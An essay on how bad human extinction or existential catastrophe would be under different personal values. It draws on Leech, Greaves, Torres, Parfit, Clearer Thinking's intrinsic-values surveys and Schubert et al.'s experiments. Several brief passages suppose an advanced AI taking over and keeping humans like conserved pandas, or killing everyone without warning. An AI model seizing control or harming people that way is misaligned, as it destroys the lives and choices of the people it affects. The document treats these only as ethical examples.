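# How bad existential catastrophe is on different values: nuclear war, bioterrorism and advanced AI

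## The argument and its terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. Nuclear war, bioterrorism and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are among the possible causes that researchers discuss most. People who agree that such an event would be terrible often disagree about why. A utilitarian may think first of the happiness that would be lost, while a scientist may think of the questions that would go unanswered. One argument is that they don't need to settle this disagreement, because nearly anything a person cares about needs somebody alive to enjoy it or carry it on.

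Gavin Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, gives a short version of the argument, which he describes as an old one whose source he could not find. He imagines a person who thinks that art is the only thing that makes life worth living. This person might spend their days in galleries, or go into finance to fund artists, or campaign for public arts money. Leech suggests that they should also pay attention to the ways the world might end, for this reason:

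1. Aesthetic experience is good in itself.
2. If life went extinct, all aesthetic experience would stop and there would never be any more.
3. So it is good to reduce the risk of extinction, even if the only point is to keep aesthetic experience possible.

The same argument works for intrinsic values other than art, such as friendship, knowledge or punctuality. An intrinsic value is something a person values for its own sake and not for what it brings. Leech borrows a list of candidates from Caspar Oesterheld, which has well over a hundred entries, from abundance to wisdom.

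The discussion under Leech's post brought out some limits to this. Step 2 concerns the extinction of life, not of humanity. The difference hardly matters for art, but it matters a great deal to somebody who values wild nature, since nature might do rather well without people. Leech answered that even a deep ecologist who sided with human extinction would have to oppose anything that ends all life, and he thought this covered the man-made risks. A commenter objected that some small organisms would survive a nuclear winter and that nobody could build a pathogen that attacks every species. Leech agreed, and said he had been thinking of AI and nanotechnology. So somebody who values wild nature may have a reason to fear AI but much less reason to fear nuclear war or bioterrorism.

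Another commenter pointed out that the blank can be filled with bad things as easily as good ones. Oesterheld's list already includes pain, suffering and racism. Extinction would end all suffering and prevent any more, so someone who cares only about suffering can use the same three steps to reach the opposite conclusion. Leech replied that few people hold the absence of a bad thing as their primary value. The commenter thought that people agree more about bad things than about good ones, which makes it a question of weight. That seems right. The argument works for one good at a time, and a person who also wants to be rid of certain things has to weigh these against the goods before they know how good or bad extinction would be on their values overall.

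### Three claims

Leech readily admits that "the end of the world is bad" is no revelation. The interesting question is what else might follow. It is easy to confuse the claims that the catastrophe would be bad, that it deserves concern and that preventing it should come first, but each needs different support.

How bad a catastrophe would be depends on what people would lose if it happened, not on how likely it is. People can therefore judge the badness of an event that will never happen.

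How much concern a catastrophe warrants depends on its probability as well as on what would be lost. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts could destroy much of the ozone layer and perhaps make Earth uninhabitable. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, puts their frequency in Earth's vicinity at one every 250 to 500 million years, which is a chance of between one in 5 million and one in 2.5 million per century. Hardly anyone worries about this, although the loss could be total. The standard way to combine probability and loss is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss.

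The two factors are not always independent, though. Leech at first excused anyone who was well over 99% confident that extinction will not happen. He withdrew the excuse after coming across the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that if extinction is that unlikely, humanity probably has a very long future and so more to lose. Leech is unsure what the argument assumes beyond a low discount on the future and some minimal return on effort. It can only persuade people who give weight to that long future.

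A person also needs a way to reduce the risk, and a comparison with what else the same effort could achieve, before concluding that prevention should come first. An art lover who can do nothing about the odds of nuclear war should fund painters instead. Leech finds it implausible that one lifetime spent directly on a good could outweigh every future instance of it, at least for someone who judges acts by their consequences and gives reasonable weight to future lives.

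Even under those conditions, reducing existential risk can be the worse choice. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research group Forethought, describes an invented case in which a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If a future with neither extinction nor this loss is worth 100 units, refusing the world government gives an expected value of 99 units and accepting it gives 95. A person who always put existential risk first would accept it, and so choose the worse option. Although the case was designed to produce this result, it shows that knowing an action reduces the risk of extinction is not enough to decide whether to take it, even for someone who cares only about the long-term future.

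The people Leech exempts from the argument reject different claims in it. Someone who thinks life is bad on balance does not accept that the catastrophe would be bad. Someone nearly certain that nothing can change the odds may be worried and still have no reason to act. People who put those close to them ahead of any number of strangers can agree that the catastrophe would be dreadful and still give their time to something else. So can people who think they should live up to a value rather than bring about more of it. Leech also warns that convergence is often suspicious when people are persuading themselves or others. This suspicion applies most to the priority claim, because that claim also depends on facts about the world, which cannot be derived from a list of values.

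### What counts as a catastrophe

Extinction is the simplest of the terms. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that to cause it, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans everywhere they live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The standard example is an asteroid like the ten-kilometre one that struck 66 million years ago and probably wiped out the dinosaurs. Some scholars believe that some human populations would survive even an impact of that size.

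A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Researchers use different thresholds. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, which is now more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. A probability of "global catastrophe" therefore means little without a stated threshold.

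An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a much smaller population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds the example of an AI that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* around much as people now conserve giant pandas.

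How much is "most"? Greaves compares definitions based on extinction, on lost value, on lost expected value and on lost potential, and favours expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. One version that she considers counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is value, and X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the drop in expected value when C occurs. The bracket on the right is the drop extinction would bring, and α is a large fraction. Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would do for α. An event is therefore an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as extinction. Something can count as "permanent" without being certain to last. Greaves describes a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, and it seems perverse to deny that this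 is an existential catastrophe because of that 1%.

The formula measures how bad an event is by comparing it with extinction. As Greaves says, it picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad, so anyone who doubts that it is needs a different measure.

The word "human" is also ambiguous. Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk is the most widely used, writes of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Greaves holds that a successor species with our intelligence and sentience could replace us without catastrophe. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that if an AI killed everyone on Earth and itself counted as "humanity", human extinction would not have happened. Two people can therefore agree that human extinction must be avoided even if one hopes that a successor will replace our species and the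 other dreads it. It is safer to use "human extinction" only for the end of *Homo sapiens*, and to consider the worth of any successors when judging how much was lost.

### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres distinguishes two meanings of "extinction". Going Extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any pain and death it involves, while Being Extinct is the state of there being no more humans. The difference is like that between dying and being dead, in that a person may fear one without fearing the other.

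Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts the disagreements by what people add to it.

Equivalence theorists think that extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad. On this view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and the species faded away, nothing bad would have happened. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded from a view of this kind that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. Torres, who holds the equivalence view with some qualifications, still thinks that a violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe, because it would have the most victims. People who knew that everyone was about to die might also suffer a kind of despair that smaller disasters do not cause.

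Further-loss theorists hold that Being Extinct is bad in addition to the suffering and deaths. The extra loss might be future happiness, unfinished projects such as a complete science, or the only beings in the universe who can act for moral reasons. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

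Pro-extinctionists think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most accept the consensus view and reject killing, though a few fringe groups have called for murder. David Benatar, the best-known pro-extinctionist today, allows extinction only through people choosing not to have children.

Torres imagines a disaster that becomes worse as the share of humanity it kills rises towards 100%. When it reaches 100%, equivalence theorists think the badness levels off, further-loss theorists think it jumps, perhaps enormously, and pro-extinctionists think it drops. Derek Parfit made the further-loss idea famous by comparing the deaths of 99% and of 100% of people.

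This classification divides step 2 of Leech's argument into two parts. Extinction *stops* the art that people are making and enjoying now, and it *prevents* all later art. An equivalence theorist can accept the first part as some of what the victims lose when they die, but will not count the second, because it goes beyond what the victims lose. Leech's claim that one lifetime of direct work could hardly outweigh all future instances of a good rests entirely on the second part. So although the argument is neutral about which good goes in the blank, much of its force depends on a view about future goods that many people do not hold.

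### Whose potential?

Bostrom defines an existential risk partly by the destruction of "potential for desirable future development", and Ord by the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that nobody can say what destroys our potential without saying what would fulfil it, and that this builds contested values into the term. They trace those values to the field's founding texts, which draw on utilitarianism and the hope of enhanced, "posthuman" lives. Bostrom counts failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would fall into the same category as one that died in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp suspect most people would find this odd.

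Ord does not specify what humanity's "potential" is, and proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on the question. Cremer and Kemp reply that we have to know what we are protecting before we can tell what threatens it, and that the choices made in pursuing safety already involve trade-offs between values. Vague definitions also hide a researcher's values and leave it unclear how large or how permanent a loss has to be to count as existential. Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction. They want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction and other catastrophes separately from the ethics of how bad they would be.

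One reply is that each person can fill in Leech's blank according to their own values. Someone who prizes equality and has no interest in technology may decide that the billion quiet years would lose nothing of importance. For a personal assessment this answers much of the objection, because the values are stated and nobody else has to share them. The reply has a drawback, which Greaves describes in a note. People with different values can agree about which events fit a descriptive definition and disagree about how bad those events are, whereas under an evaluative definition they agree about how bad an existential catastrophe is and disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either kind of definition.

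The descriptive option looks better for anyone who uses experts' probabilities. An expert's probability of "existential catastrophe" covers whatever that expert counts as lost potential, so a reader with different values cannot simply multiply it by their own estimate of the loss. It is better to name the outcome, such as extinction or a permanent world dictatorship, and then ask how bad it would be.

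This also sets the order of the work. A person first lists what they value for its own sake and how they value it. They then work out what would be lost, by those values, in each named outcome, treating Going Extinct and Being Extinct separately. They then know which outcomes a probability has to cover, and can choose one for nuclear war, for bioterrorism and for advanced AI. Multiplying each probability by the corresponding loss gives the expected loss. Finally, they compare lowering the risk with other uses of their time and money, which also requires an estimate of how far their own effort could lower it.

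## Listing what one values and how one values it

The assessment starts with a list of what a person values for its own sake, which philosophers call intrinsic values. Most people have never written such a list, and a first draft will usually include things they value mainly as a means to something else, such as money, a good job or a stable government. These are instrumental values, and a person has to separate them from intrinsic values before working out what a catastrophe would take away.

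One way to list what one values is to keep asking why each thing is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of someone who might say that helping others is good because it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Sooner or later the person can only answer that something just is good, and that thing is an intrinsic value.

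Greenberg and Ace (2023) propose a more direct test in *Valuism*, which is to imagine that a thing existed but led to nothing else good, and to ask whether one would still value it. A pile of food that nobody wanted or could get nourishment or pleasure from would be worthless, so food is an instrumental value. Happiness passes the test for almost everyone, but freedom is less clear. Greenberg and Ace describe a fictional woman, Althea, who believes that she values freedom for its own sake until she realises that she wouldn't care about it if freer people were no happier, which means that her intrinsic value is other people's happiness.

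If Althea listed both freedom and happiness, she would count the same loss twice. She should still ask how a catastrophe would affect freedom, since people with less of it might be less happy, but she should count the loss under happiness.

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a similar test, asking what would be good if it existed in complete isolation. He thought it absurd to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. Spencer Greenberg gave a modern version in his 2018 talk *Intrinsic Values*, comparing a world with 30 units of happiness per person to one with 29.9. In the happier world, machines convince people that they are winning the Nobel Prize every second of their lives, while people in the other have mostly accurate beliefs. Anyone who prefers the slightly less happy world seems to value something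 besides happiness, most obviously truth.

These experiments are easy to get wrong. Greenberg gives the example of a person who imagines a heap of gold coins that cannot buy anything, but still finds it valuable because they are secretly picturing a gold statue of themselves. People also confuse the values they think they should have with the ones they do have. Greenberg doubts people who say they have fun only to avoid burning out. He once thought he was a utilitarian, but later decided that he also cared about people believing true things and about not doing a great deal of harm while doing good. The same mistake could badly distort a judgement about extinction. A person who has adopted a theory on which only total happiness matters will judge extinction by that theory, even though they may value other things too.

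In Valuism, Greenberg and Ace's approach to life, a person works out what they intrinsically value and then uses effective methods to create more of it. By "value" they mean a psychological fact about a person, so Valuism does not depend on objective moral truth. Neither does an assessment that starts from a list of what someone values. That person can use it to judge how bad a catastrophe would be on their values, but not whether those are the right values to have.

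### What people report valuing

Greenberg founded Clearer Thinking, a website with free tools for making decisions, and one of these is the Intrinsic Values Test. To build it, according to Muir (2020), the team collected over 3,000 possible intrinsic values and sorted them into 22 categories. The test has 92 candidate values, written as short statements such as "That I feel happy". People first learn what an intrinsic value is and then rate each statement:

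- −1 if they do not value it.
- 0 if they value it only because of what it causes.
- 1 to 5 if they value it intrinsically, with 1 for "slightly important" and 5 for "incredibly important".

Greenberg and Ace report results from 2,106 people who finished the test. Most people have more than one intrinsic value, and almost everyone has some that are not just about themselves. Greenberg and Ace divide values into those about the self, those about one's community (friends, family and others who are special to a person) and universal ones.

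In an earlier survey with 60 candidate values, Greenberg found that 74% of his US sample intrinsically valued their own happiness, 69% the happiness of people they know, and 57% people's freedom to pursue what they choose. Among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, 80% valued their own happiness and 42% valued continuing to learn. So even people drawn to a single universal goal tend to value other things too. Most people will therefore need to apply Leech's argument to several values.

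Values also vary with politics. Clearer Thinking's *Do progressives and conservatives hold opposing values?* (2019), a separate study of 321 people in the US, compared scores on the 92 values with where people placed themselves between left and right. Spirituality had the strongest correlation with conservatism (r = 0.49), followed by purity (0.31) and virtue (0.20). Diversity (0.38), freedom (0.34), nature (0.32) and learning (0.20) correlated with being progressive. These correlations were substantially stronger than those with gender, education or income, but still too modest to reliably predict a person's values from their politics. Squaring the correlations shows that political position accounts for about 12% of the variation in people's scores for freedom and 4% for virtue.

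The wording of the statements also matters. Many people were surprised that freedom came out as a progressive value. Clearer Thinking suggests this may be because the six statements about freedom concerned individual autonomy, such as free choice about one's own body, rather than laws. The result for virtue is somewhat mixed. Of its ten statements, the five with a correlation of at least 0.1 all leaned conservative, while four others leaned very slightly progressive.

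Some of the differences bear directly on extinction. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018), a detailed account of the 60-value survey, reports that the values most associated with conservatives included humanity not being replaced by a more intelligent life form, while those most associated with progressives included reducing animal suffering and protecting nature from human damage. Disagreements over AI successors and wild nature may therefore run partly along political lines. These are associations between groups, though, and Clearer Thinking notes that individuals hold far more varied values than their political side does collectively.

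The samples limit how far these figures generalize. The 2,106 people chose to take a free online test about their values and finished it, so they are probably more reflective than average and more interested in the subject. Participants in the 60-value survey came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, Greenberg's Facebook page and an effective altruism group. Over two-thirds of those in the final analysis (147 of 215) identified at least partly as effective altruists. Each of the two studies of politics used either a similar convenience sample or a US sample, and Greenberg and Ace present their examples of common values as ones that "westerners have". None of this shows what people in China, India or Nigeria would list.

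Relying on self-reports is another problem. Clearer Thinking removed about 30% of the data from the 60-value survey because people seemed not to understand what an intrinsic value is, and warned that the remaining ratings are only correlated with what people really value. Giving people a long list to rate may also encourage them to claim more values than they would unprompted. The test is still useful, partly because there are few alternatives. According to Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023), psychologists who study values often do not separate intrinsic from instrumental ones. The safest conclusion is that many people hold several intrinsic values and that these usually extend beyond themselves, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

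### Four questions about each value

Even a good list does not settle what a catastrophe would cost. Two people can both write down "happiness" and disagree about whether extinction would be any worse than a bad car accident. For each value, a person also needs to answer four questions:

1. Whose good does it cover: mine, that of people close to me, or everyone's?
2. Do people who are not yet born count?
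3. Do I promote the value or honour it?
4. Does more of it always make things better, or is there such a thing as enough?

How far a loss extends depends on whose good a value covers. The test has separate happiness statements for "I", "the people I know personally" and "people all around the world", and someone may rate one highly but not the others. Someone may also accept that happiness is good for each person who has it without thinking that everyone's happiness is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a healthy villain, whose health is good for him even though others may reasonably wish he were less healthy.

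Suppose someone recognises duties only to ten people close to them. A global catastrophe would still be a disaster by their values. If it killed 10% of the world's population at random, they would on average lose one of the ten, and the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the deaths were independent. Real deaths would cluster, so some people would lose nobody and others nearly everyone. Extinction would kill all ten. But this person has little reason to work on behalf of strangers. They would value a project that made eight billion people safer only for what it did for their ten, and they could probably do more for the ten by looking after their health or moving them away from a likely target. They might well support cheap measures against nuclear war, but it would be odd for them to make a career of preventing it.

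How much of the badness can lie in Being Extinct, as opposed to Going Extinct, depends on whether the unborn count. The test's two statements about beauty differ in this respect. Regularly experiencing beauty oneself ends with one's own death in any case, but extinction would permanently defeat the value "That beautiful things continue to come into existence", at least as far as human art is concerned. A person may also take a middle position, caring how life goes for whoever will exist but seeing no loss if there are no such people, because nobody is there to miss out. Philosophers disagree about whether that is coherent, but many people find it natural.

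The distinction between promoting and honouring a value comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. To promote a value is to bring about more of it, and to honour it is to live up to it in one's own acts. *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (Pettit, 2000) uses the example of non-violence. A pacifist who honours non-violence will not fight, even if refusing means more violence overall, while one who promotes it would fight a war that would really end all wars. Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War, but Russell supported fighting the Second and Quakers generally did not. The two approaches often agree in practice, so people can easily be unsure which one is theirs.

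Greenberg's own list of values includes reducing suffering, but also being honest, keeping his commitments and not harming others by his behaviour. These last three look more like things to honour than to promote, even though valuism's aim of creating more of what one values sounds like promoting. For example, it would be strange to tell a lie because it caused two other people to be honest.

Pettit argues that honouring a value has a drawback. If I judge that an act is right, I seem to have a reason to prefer that it happens. So if it is right for anyone in my position to be non-violent, I have a reason to prefer that they all are, and the best way to achieve this may sometimes be to threaten violence myself. To resist this conclusion, I have to hold that the rightness of an act gives a reason only to the person who would do it. My non-violence would then be right without giving you any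 reason to want it. Pettit considers this drawback serious, though not necessarily decisive. I suspect many people who honour a value would accept it.

The question of how much is enough concerns how losses add up. Greenberg observes that some values are easy to satisfy, while others, such as wanting no suffering in the world, are almost impossible to satisfy. He also asks whether the suffering of a thousand people is only twice as bad as that of one, or much worse than that. Someone whose concern grows in proportion to the numbers will find extinction far worse than a disaster that kills a million people, while someone whose concern levels off early may see little difference.

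### How the answers change the loss of freedom

A person who values only their own freedom would lose the same amount if everyone died in an engineered pandemic as if a dictatorship took permanent control of the world without killing anyone. Either way, they would lose the rest of their free life, just as they would if they alone died or went to prison for life. If they value the freedom of everyone alive, the loss covers billions of people.

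Counting later generations adds to the loss, but how much depends on how one values their freedom. For someone who wants there to be free people in the future, the pandemic and the dictatorship both destroy everything they hoped for. For someone who only wants whoever exists to be free, the pandemic causes no further loss once everyone has died, while the dictatorship denies freedom to each new generation and so could be the worse of the two.

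Suppose a government could greatly reduce the risk of the pandemic by monitoring everyone's movements and messages. Somebody who promotes freedom might help run the scheme, because dead people have no freedom. Somebody who honours freedom might refuse to spy on others, even while agreeing that the pandemic would be a terrible loss of freedom.

Suppose the pandemic killed 99% of people and left about 80 million survivors in free societies. Nearly all freedom would be lost if more freedom is always better, but none would be lost if it is enough that free societies exist somewhere, although the deaths would still count heavily under other values. Extinction would be a loss on both views because it would end the last free society. It would not be a loss of this kind to someone who thinks it is enough that free societies once existed.

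### Three people

The rest of the assessment uses three invented people, A, B and C, as examples. A values happiness and longevity for themselves and their family, and gives no weight to the unborn, including possible grandchildren. B values learning and legacy, and wants humanity to understand more and later people to carry on some of B's work. C wants there to be free people, now and in later generations, and also values virtue, by honouring it. Real people tend to hold more values than these three do, and are often unsure how they hold them.

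| Person and value | Whose good? | Do the unborn count? | Promote or honour? | More or enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: happiness and longevity | Self and family | No | Promote | More is better |
| B: learning | Everyone | Yes, as future learners | Promote | More is better |
| B: legacy | B's own work | Yes, as people who carry it on | Promote | Enough if some people do |
| C: freedom | Everyone | Yes | Promote | More is better |
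| C: virtue | C's own conduct | Not directly | Honour | C must live up to it each time |

B needs later people to make discoveries and continue the work, but B's answers about the unborn do not commit B to caring about their welfare. B could in principle be content with a future in which they carried on the work but were unhappy doing it. C's two values can conflict, since protecting everyone's freedom might require C to deceive someone.

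## Happiness and longevity

A catastrophe that kills people takes away the years they would have lived and any happiness in those years. Extinction would also prevent the happiness of everyone who would have lived later, and counting that as a loss can make the total many thousands of times larger.

### The years taken from people now alive

If the eight billion people alive today would otherwise live another 40 years on average, extinction tomorrow would deprive them of 320 billion years of life. They would lose about 317 billion years in a catastrophe that killed 99% of them at random, and 256 billion in one that killed 80%. The real gap between 99% and 100% is probably even smaller, because the survivors would tend to live shorter and harder lives.

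Counting this loss doesn't require a view about future generations, because the victims are already alive and most of them want to keep living.

Dying a year earlier reduces a person's happiness only if that year would have been a happy one. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite surveys in which most people say they are fairly content and feel more positive than negative emotions from day to day. They also note that suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the US. They acknowledge that people may think a life worth living even if it contains more suffering than happiness, and that the misery of the worst off could be intense enough to outweigh the mild contentment of the majority. Still, it seems safe to assume that for most people, an early death would take away more good than bad.

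People who know that humanity is about to end can also lose happiness to despair, even if they don't die any sooner. Torres cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that many would become detached from much of what gives their lives value. For the people living through it, a slow extinction could therefore be worse than a disaster that killed nearly as many but that they expected humanity to survive. An AI that killed everyone without warning would cause none of this despair.

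### Whether death harms the dead

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that being dead is not bad for the person who has died, because death has not yet harmed them while they are alive, and once they are dead there is nobody left to harm. Dying can still hurt, and the fear of death can spoil a life. But if Epicurus was right, the 320 billion lost years are not a loss to anyone.

The Epicurean view matters most for an instant and painless extinction, which Torres notes some people think a godlike AI could cause. An equivalence theorist who agreed with Epicurus would find nothing bad in such an extinction. Oddly, someone who counted only felt suffering would also have to prefer that everyone died this way rather than only 99% of people, because the survivors would grieve and struggle.

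The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defended this idea in his 1970 essay *Death*. He describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. The patient does not mind, but most people would call this a terrible misfortune for him because of the life he could have had. If that is right, people can be harmed without feeling it. How bad a death is then depends on how much good the person would otherwise have had, so dying at 20 is usually worse than dying at 90.

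The deprivation account has its own problems. It is hard to say when the harm takes place, and the Roman poet Lucretius asked why people do not regret the time they missed before they were born. But people can easily check whether they accept some version of the account by asking whether they would pay to avoid dying painlessly in their sleep tonight, if nobody would miss them. Most people would, and they would probably pay more if they expected to have many good years left.

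The deprivation reply compares the life a person had with a longer life the same person could have had. Someone who is never conceived has no life to compare, so the reply does not show that anyone loses by never being born.

### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

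Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, the death of 99% of people, and the death of everyone. Nearly everyone would agree that peace is the best and the death of everyone the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between peace and 99% killed or between 99% and 100% killed. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was greater because the remaining 1% could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

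Some simple algebra shows what a person has to believe in order to agree with him. Let D be the badness of everyone now alive dying, and let L be the further loss from there being no later people. If badness grows in proportion to the number of deaths and the survivors are certain to recover, the difference between peace and 99% killed is 0.99D. The difference between 99% and 100% killed is 0.01D + L. The second difference is greater only if

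L > 0.98D

So anyone who agrees with Parfit has to think that the absence of all later people is at least about as bad as the deaths of everyone alive.

If there is a probability q that the survivors never recover, however, and the later future is lost anyway, then qL belongs to the first difference, and the condition becomes (1 − 2q)L > 0.98D. With q at 25%, L would have to exceed 1.96D. If the survivors have no better than an even chance of recovery, the second difference cannot be greater, however much one values the future. Two people who care equally about later generations can therefore answer Parfit's question differently because one is more pessimistic about the survivors' chances of recovery.

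The size of L depends on one's view of population ethics. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being (happiness minus suffering), no matter who has it or when. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a stable population and 100-year lives, there would be 500 trillion more people, over 60,000 for each person alive today. If their lives were about as good as present ones, L would be far greater than D, and almost all the badness of extinction would come from Being Extinct. Other estimates are much higher. Torres reports one of at least 10⁵⁸ people, which assumes that humanity spreads through the universe and creates people who live in computer simulations.

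Torres objects that the total view treats people as interchangeable containers for value. The view also implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller population of very happy people, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Never being born makes no one worse off, so L is zero and Being Extinct is not bad. The difference between 99% and 100% killed is then just the deaths of the last 80 million people. Those deaths would be a catastrophe, but a much smaller one than the deaths of the other 7.9 billion.

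The person-affecting view fits the thought that nobody wrongs a possible child by not having it, but many people dislike its other implications. A catastrophe would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the world would contain different people from those who would have lived without it. If the survivors' descendants led poor but tolerable lives, a strict person-affecting view would imply that the catastrophe was not worse for them, because they would never have existed otherwise. Most people also think it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to suffer terribly. Someone who adds this belief to a person-affecting view counts future misery as a reason against humanity's survival but does not count future happiness as a reason for it, which can make extinction look like an improvement.

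Giving each future life a small fraction of the weight of a present one does not lead to a moderate answer when the numbers are as large as Sagan's. If future lives had only 1% of the weight, the loss of his 500 trillion people would still be more than 600 times as great as the deaths of everyone alive. Someone who finds that absurd needs to reject the idea that the loss grows in proportion to the number of lives, rather than just lower the weight.

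### What people answer

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They first asked 183 Americans about extinction in general, and 78% said it would be bad. On average, the same people were almost neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better (4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7). The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was (r = 0.51).

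In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants considered versions of Parfit's three outcomes. These versions didn't mention nuclear war and replaced 99% with 80%, to make it more plausible that humanity could recover. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and the 100% catastrophe last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Schubert and colleagues describe people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

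They assigned each participant at random to one of five conditions:

- **Control:** a catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people.
- **Animals:** a catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras.
- **Sterilisation:** a catastrophe kills nobody but leaves 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- **Salience:** the outcomes are the same as in the control, but the text asks participants to remember the long-term consequences and explains that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe.
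- **Utopia:** unless everyone dies, humanity recovers and goes on to a very long future without war, crime or sadness.

They then repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and only the control and utopia conditions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named existential risk as the most important cause to work on. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

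| Condition | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Animals | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Salience | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when nobody prompts them. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that people feel strongly for the victims, so they focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the later consequences. The zebra and sterilisation results fit the first part of this explanation, although the sterilisation effect was not quite statistically significant among Americans (p = 0.059). The results of the salience condition fit the second part. People who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so reflection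 might push people towards Parfit's answer.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The utopia text guaranteed that the survivors would recover, while participants in the control condition did not know whether they would. Some participants may therefore have changed their answer because q fell to zero, not because they cared more about future people. The utopia text also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it did not isolate the effect of happiness. Finally, it described a perfect future and then its loss, which made it fairly obvious what participants were supposed to notice.

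Using 80% also made it easier to judge extinction uniquely bad. If recovery is certain, the further loss has to exceed only 0.6D, compared with 0.98D in Parfit's original. A test with 99% killed might well have found even fewer people who agreed with Parfit. The percentages also exclude people who ranked the outcomes in a different order, about a third of the students in the control condition.

The original team ran both repeats. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two US samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. They did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In each sample, 66% to 70% said bad, fewer than 10% said good, and the rest said neither. On average, Americans thought extinction would be worse if it were painful, but they tended to think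 it bad even without suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying.

The two sets of results are compatible. Many people seem to think that extinction involves some further loss, but not one large enough to outweigh the deaths of most people alive. Someone making their own assessment could usefully answer Parfit's question twice, first as he asked it and then assuming that the survivors will certainly recover. If their answer changes, their first answer partly reflected doubt about recovery, not only a view about the value of future people.

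### When extinction looks like no loss, or a gain

The argument so far depends on the assumption that future lives would be good if they counted at all. Some philosophers deny that any life is good, and others think that suffering should count for more than happiness. Some people who accept the total view doubt that the future will contain more good than bad.

David Benatar's antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, depends on a difference between pleasure and pain. If a person exists, their pleasures are good and their pains are bad. If the person never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is missing it. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so being born is always a harm, even for someone with a very happy life, and Being Extinct would be better than continuing to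 exist.

One objection is that Benatar treats the two absences differently without good reason. If missing pleasure is not bad when nobody is deprived of it, it is hard to see why missing pain is good when nobody is relieved. Benatar answers that the difference explains the common belief that people have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones. His critics can explain that belief differently, for example by saying that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to benefit. They can also point out that most people are glad to have been born. Benatar thinks people overrate their own lives, but his asymmetry would make birth a harm even if they judged their lives accurately.

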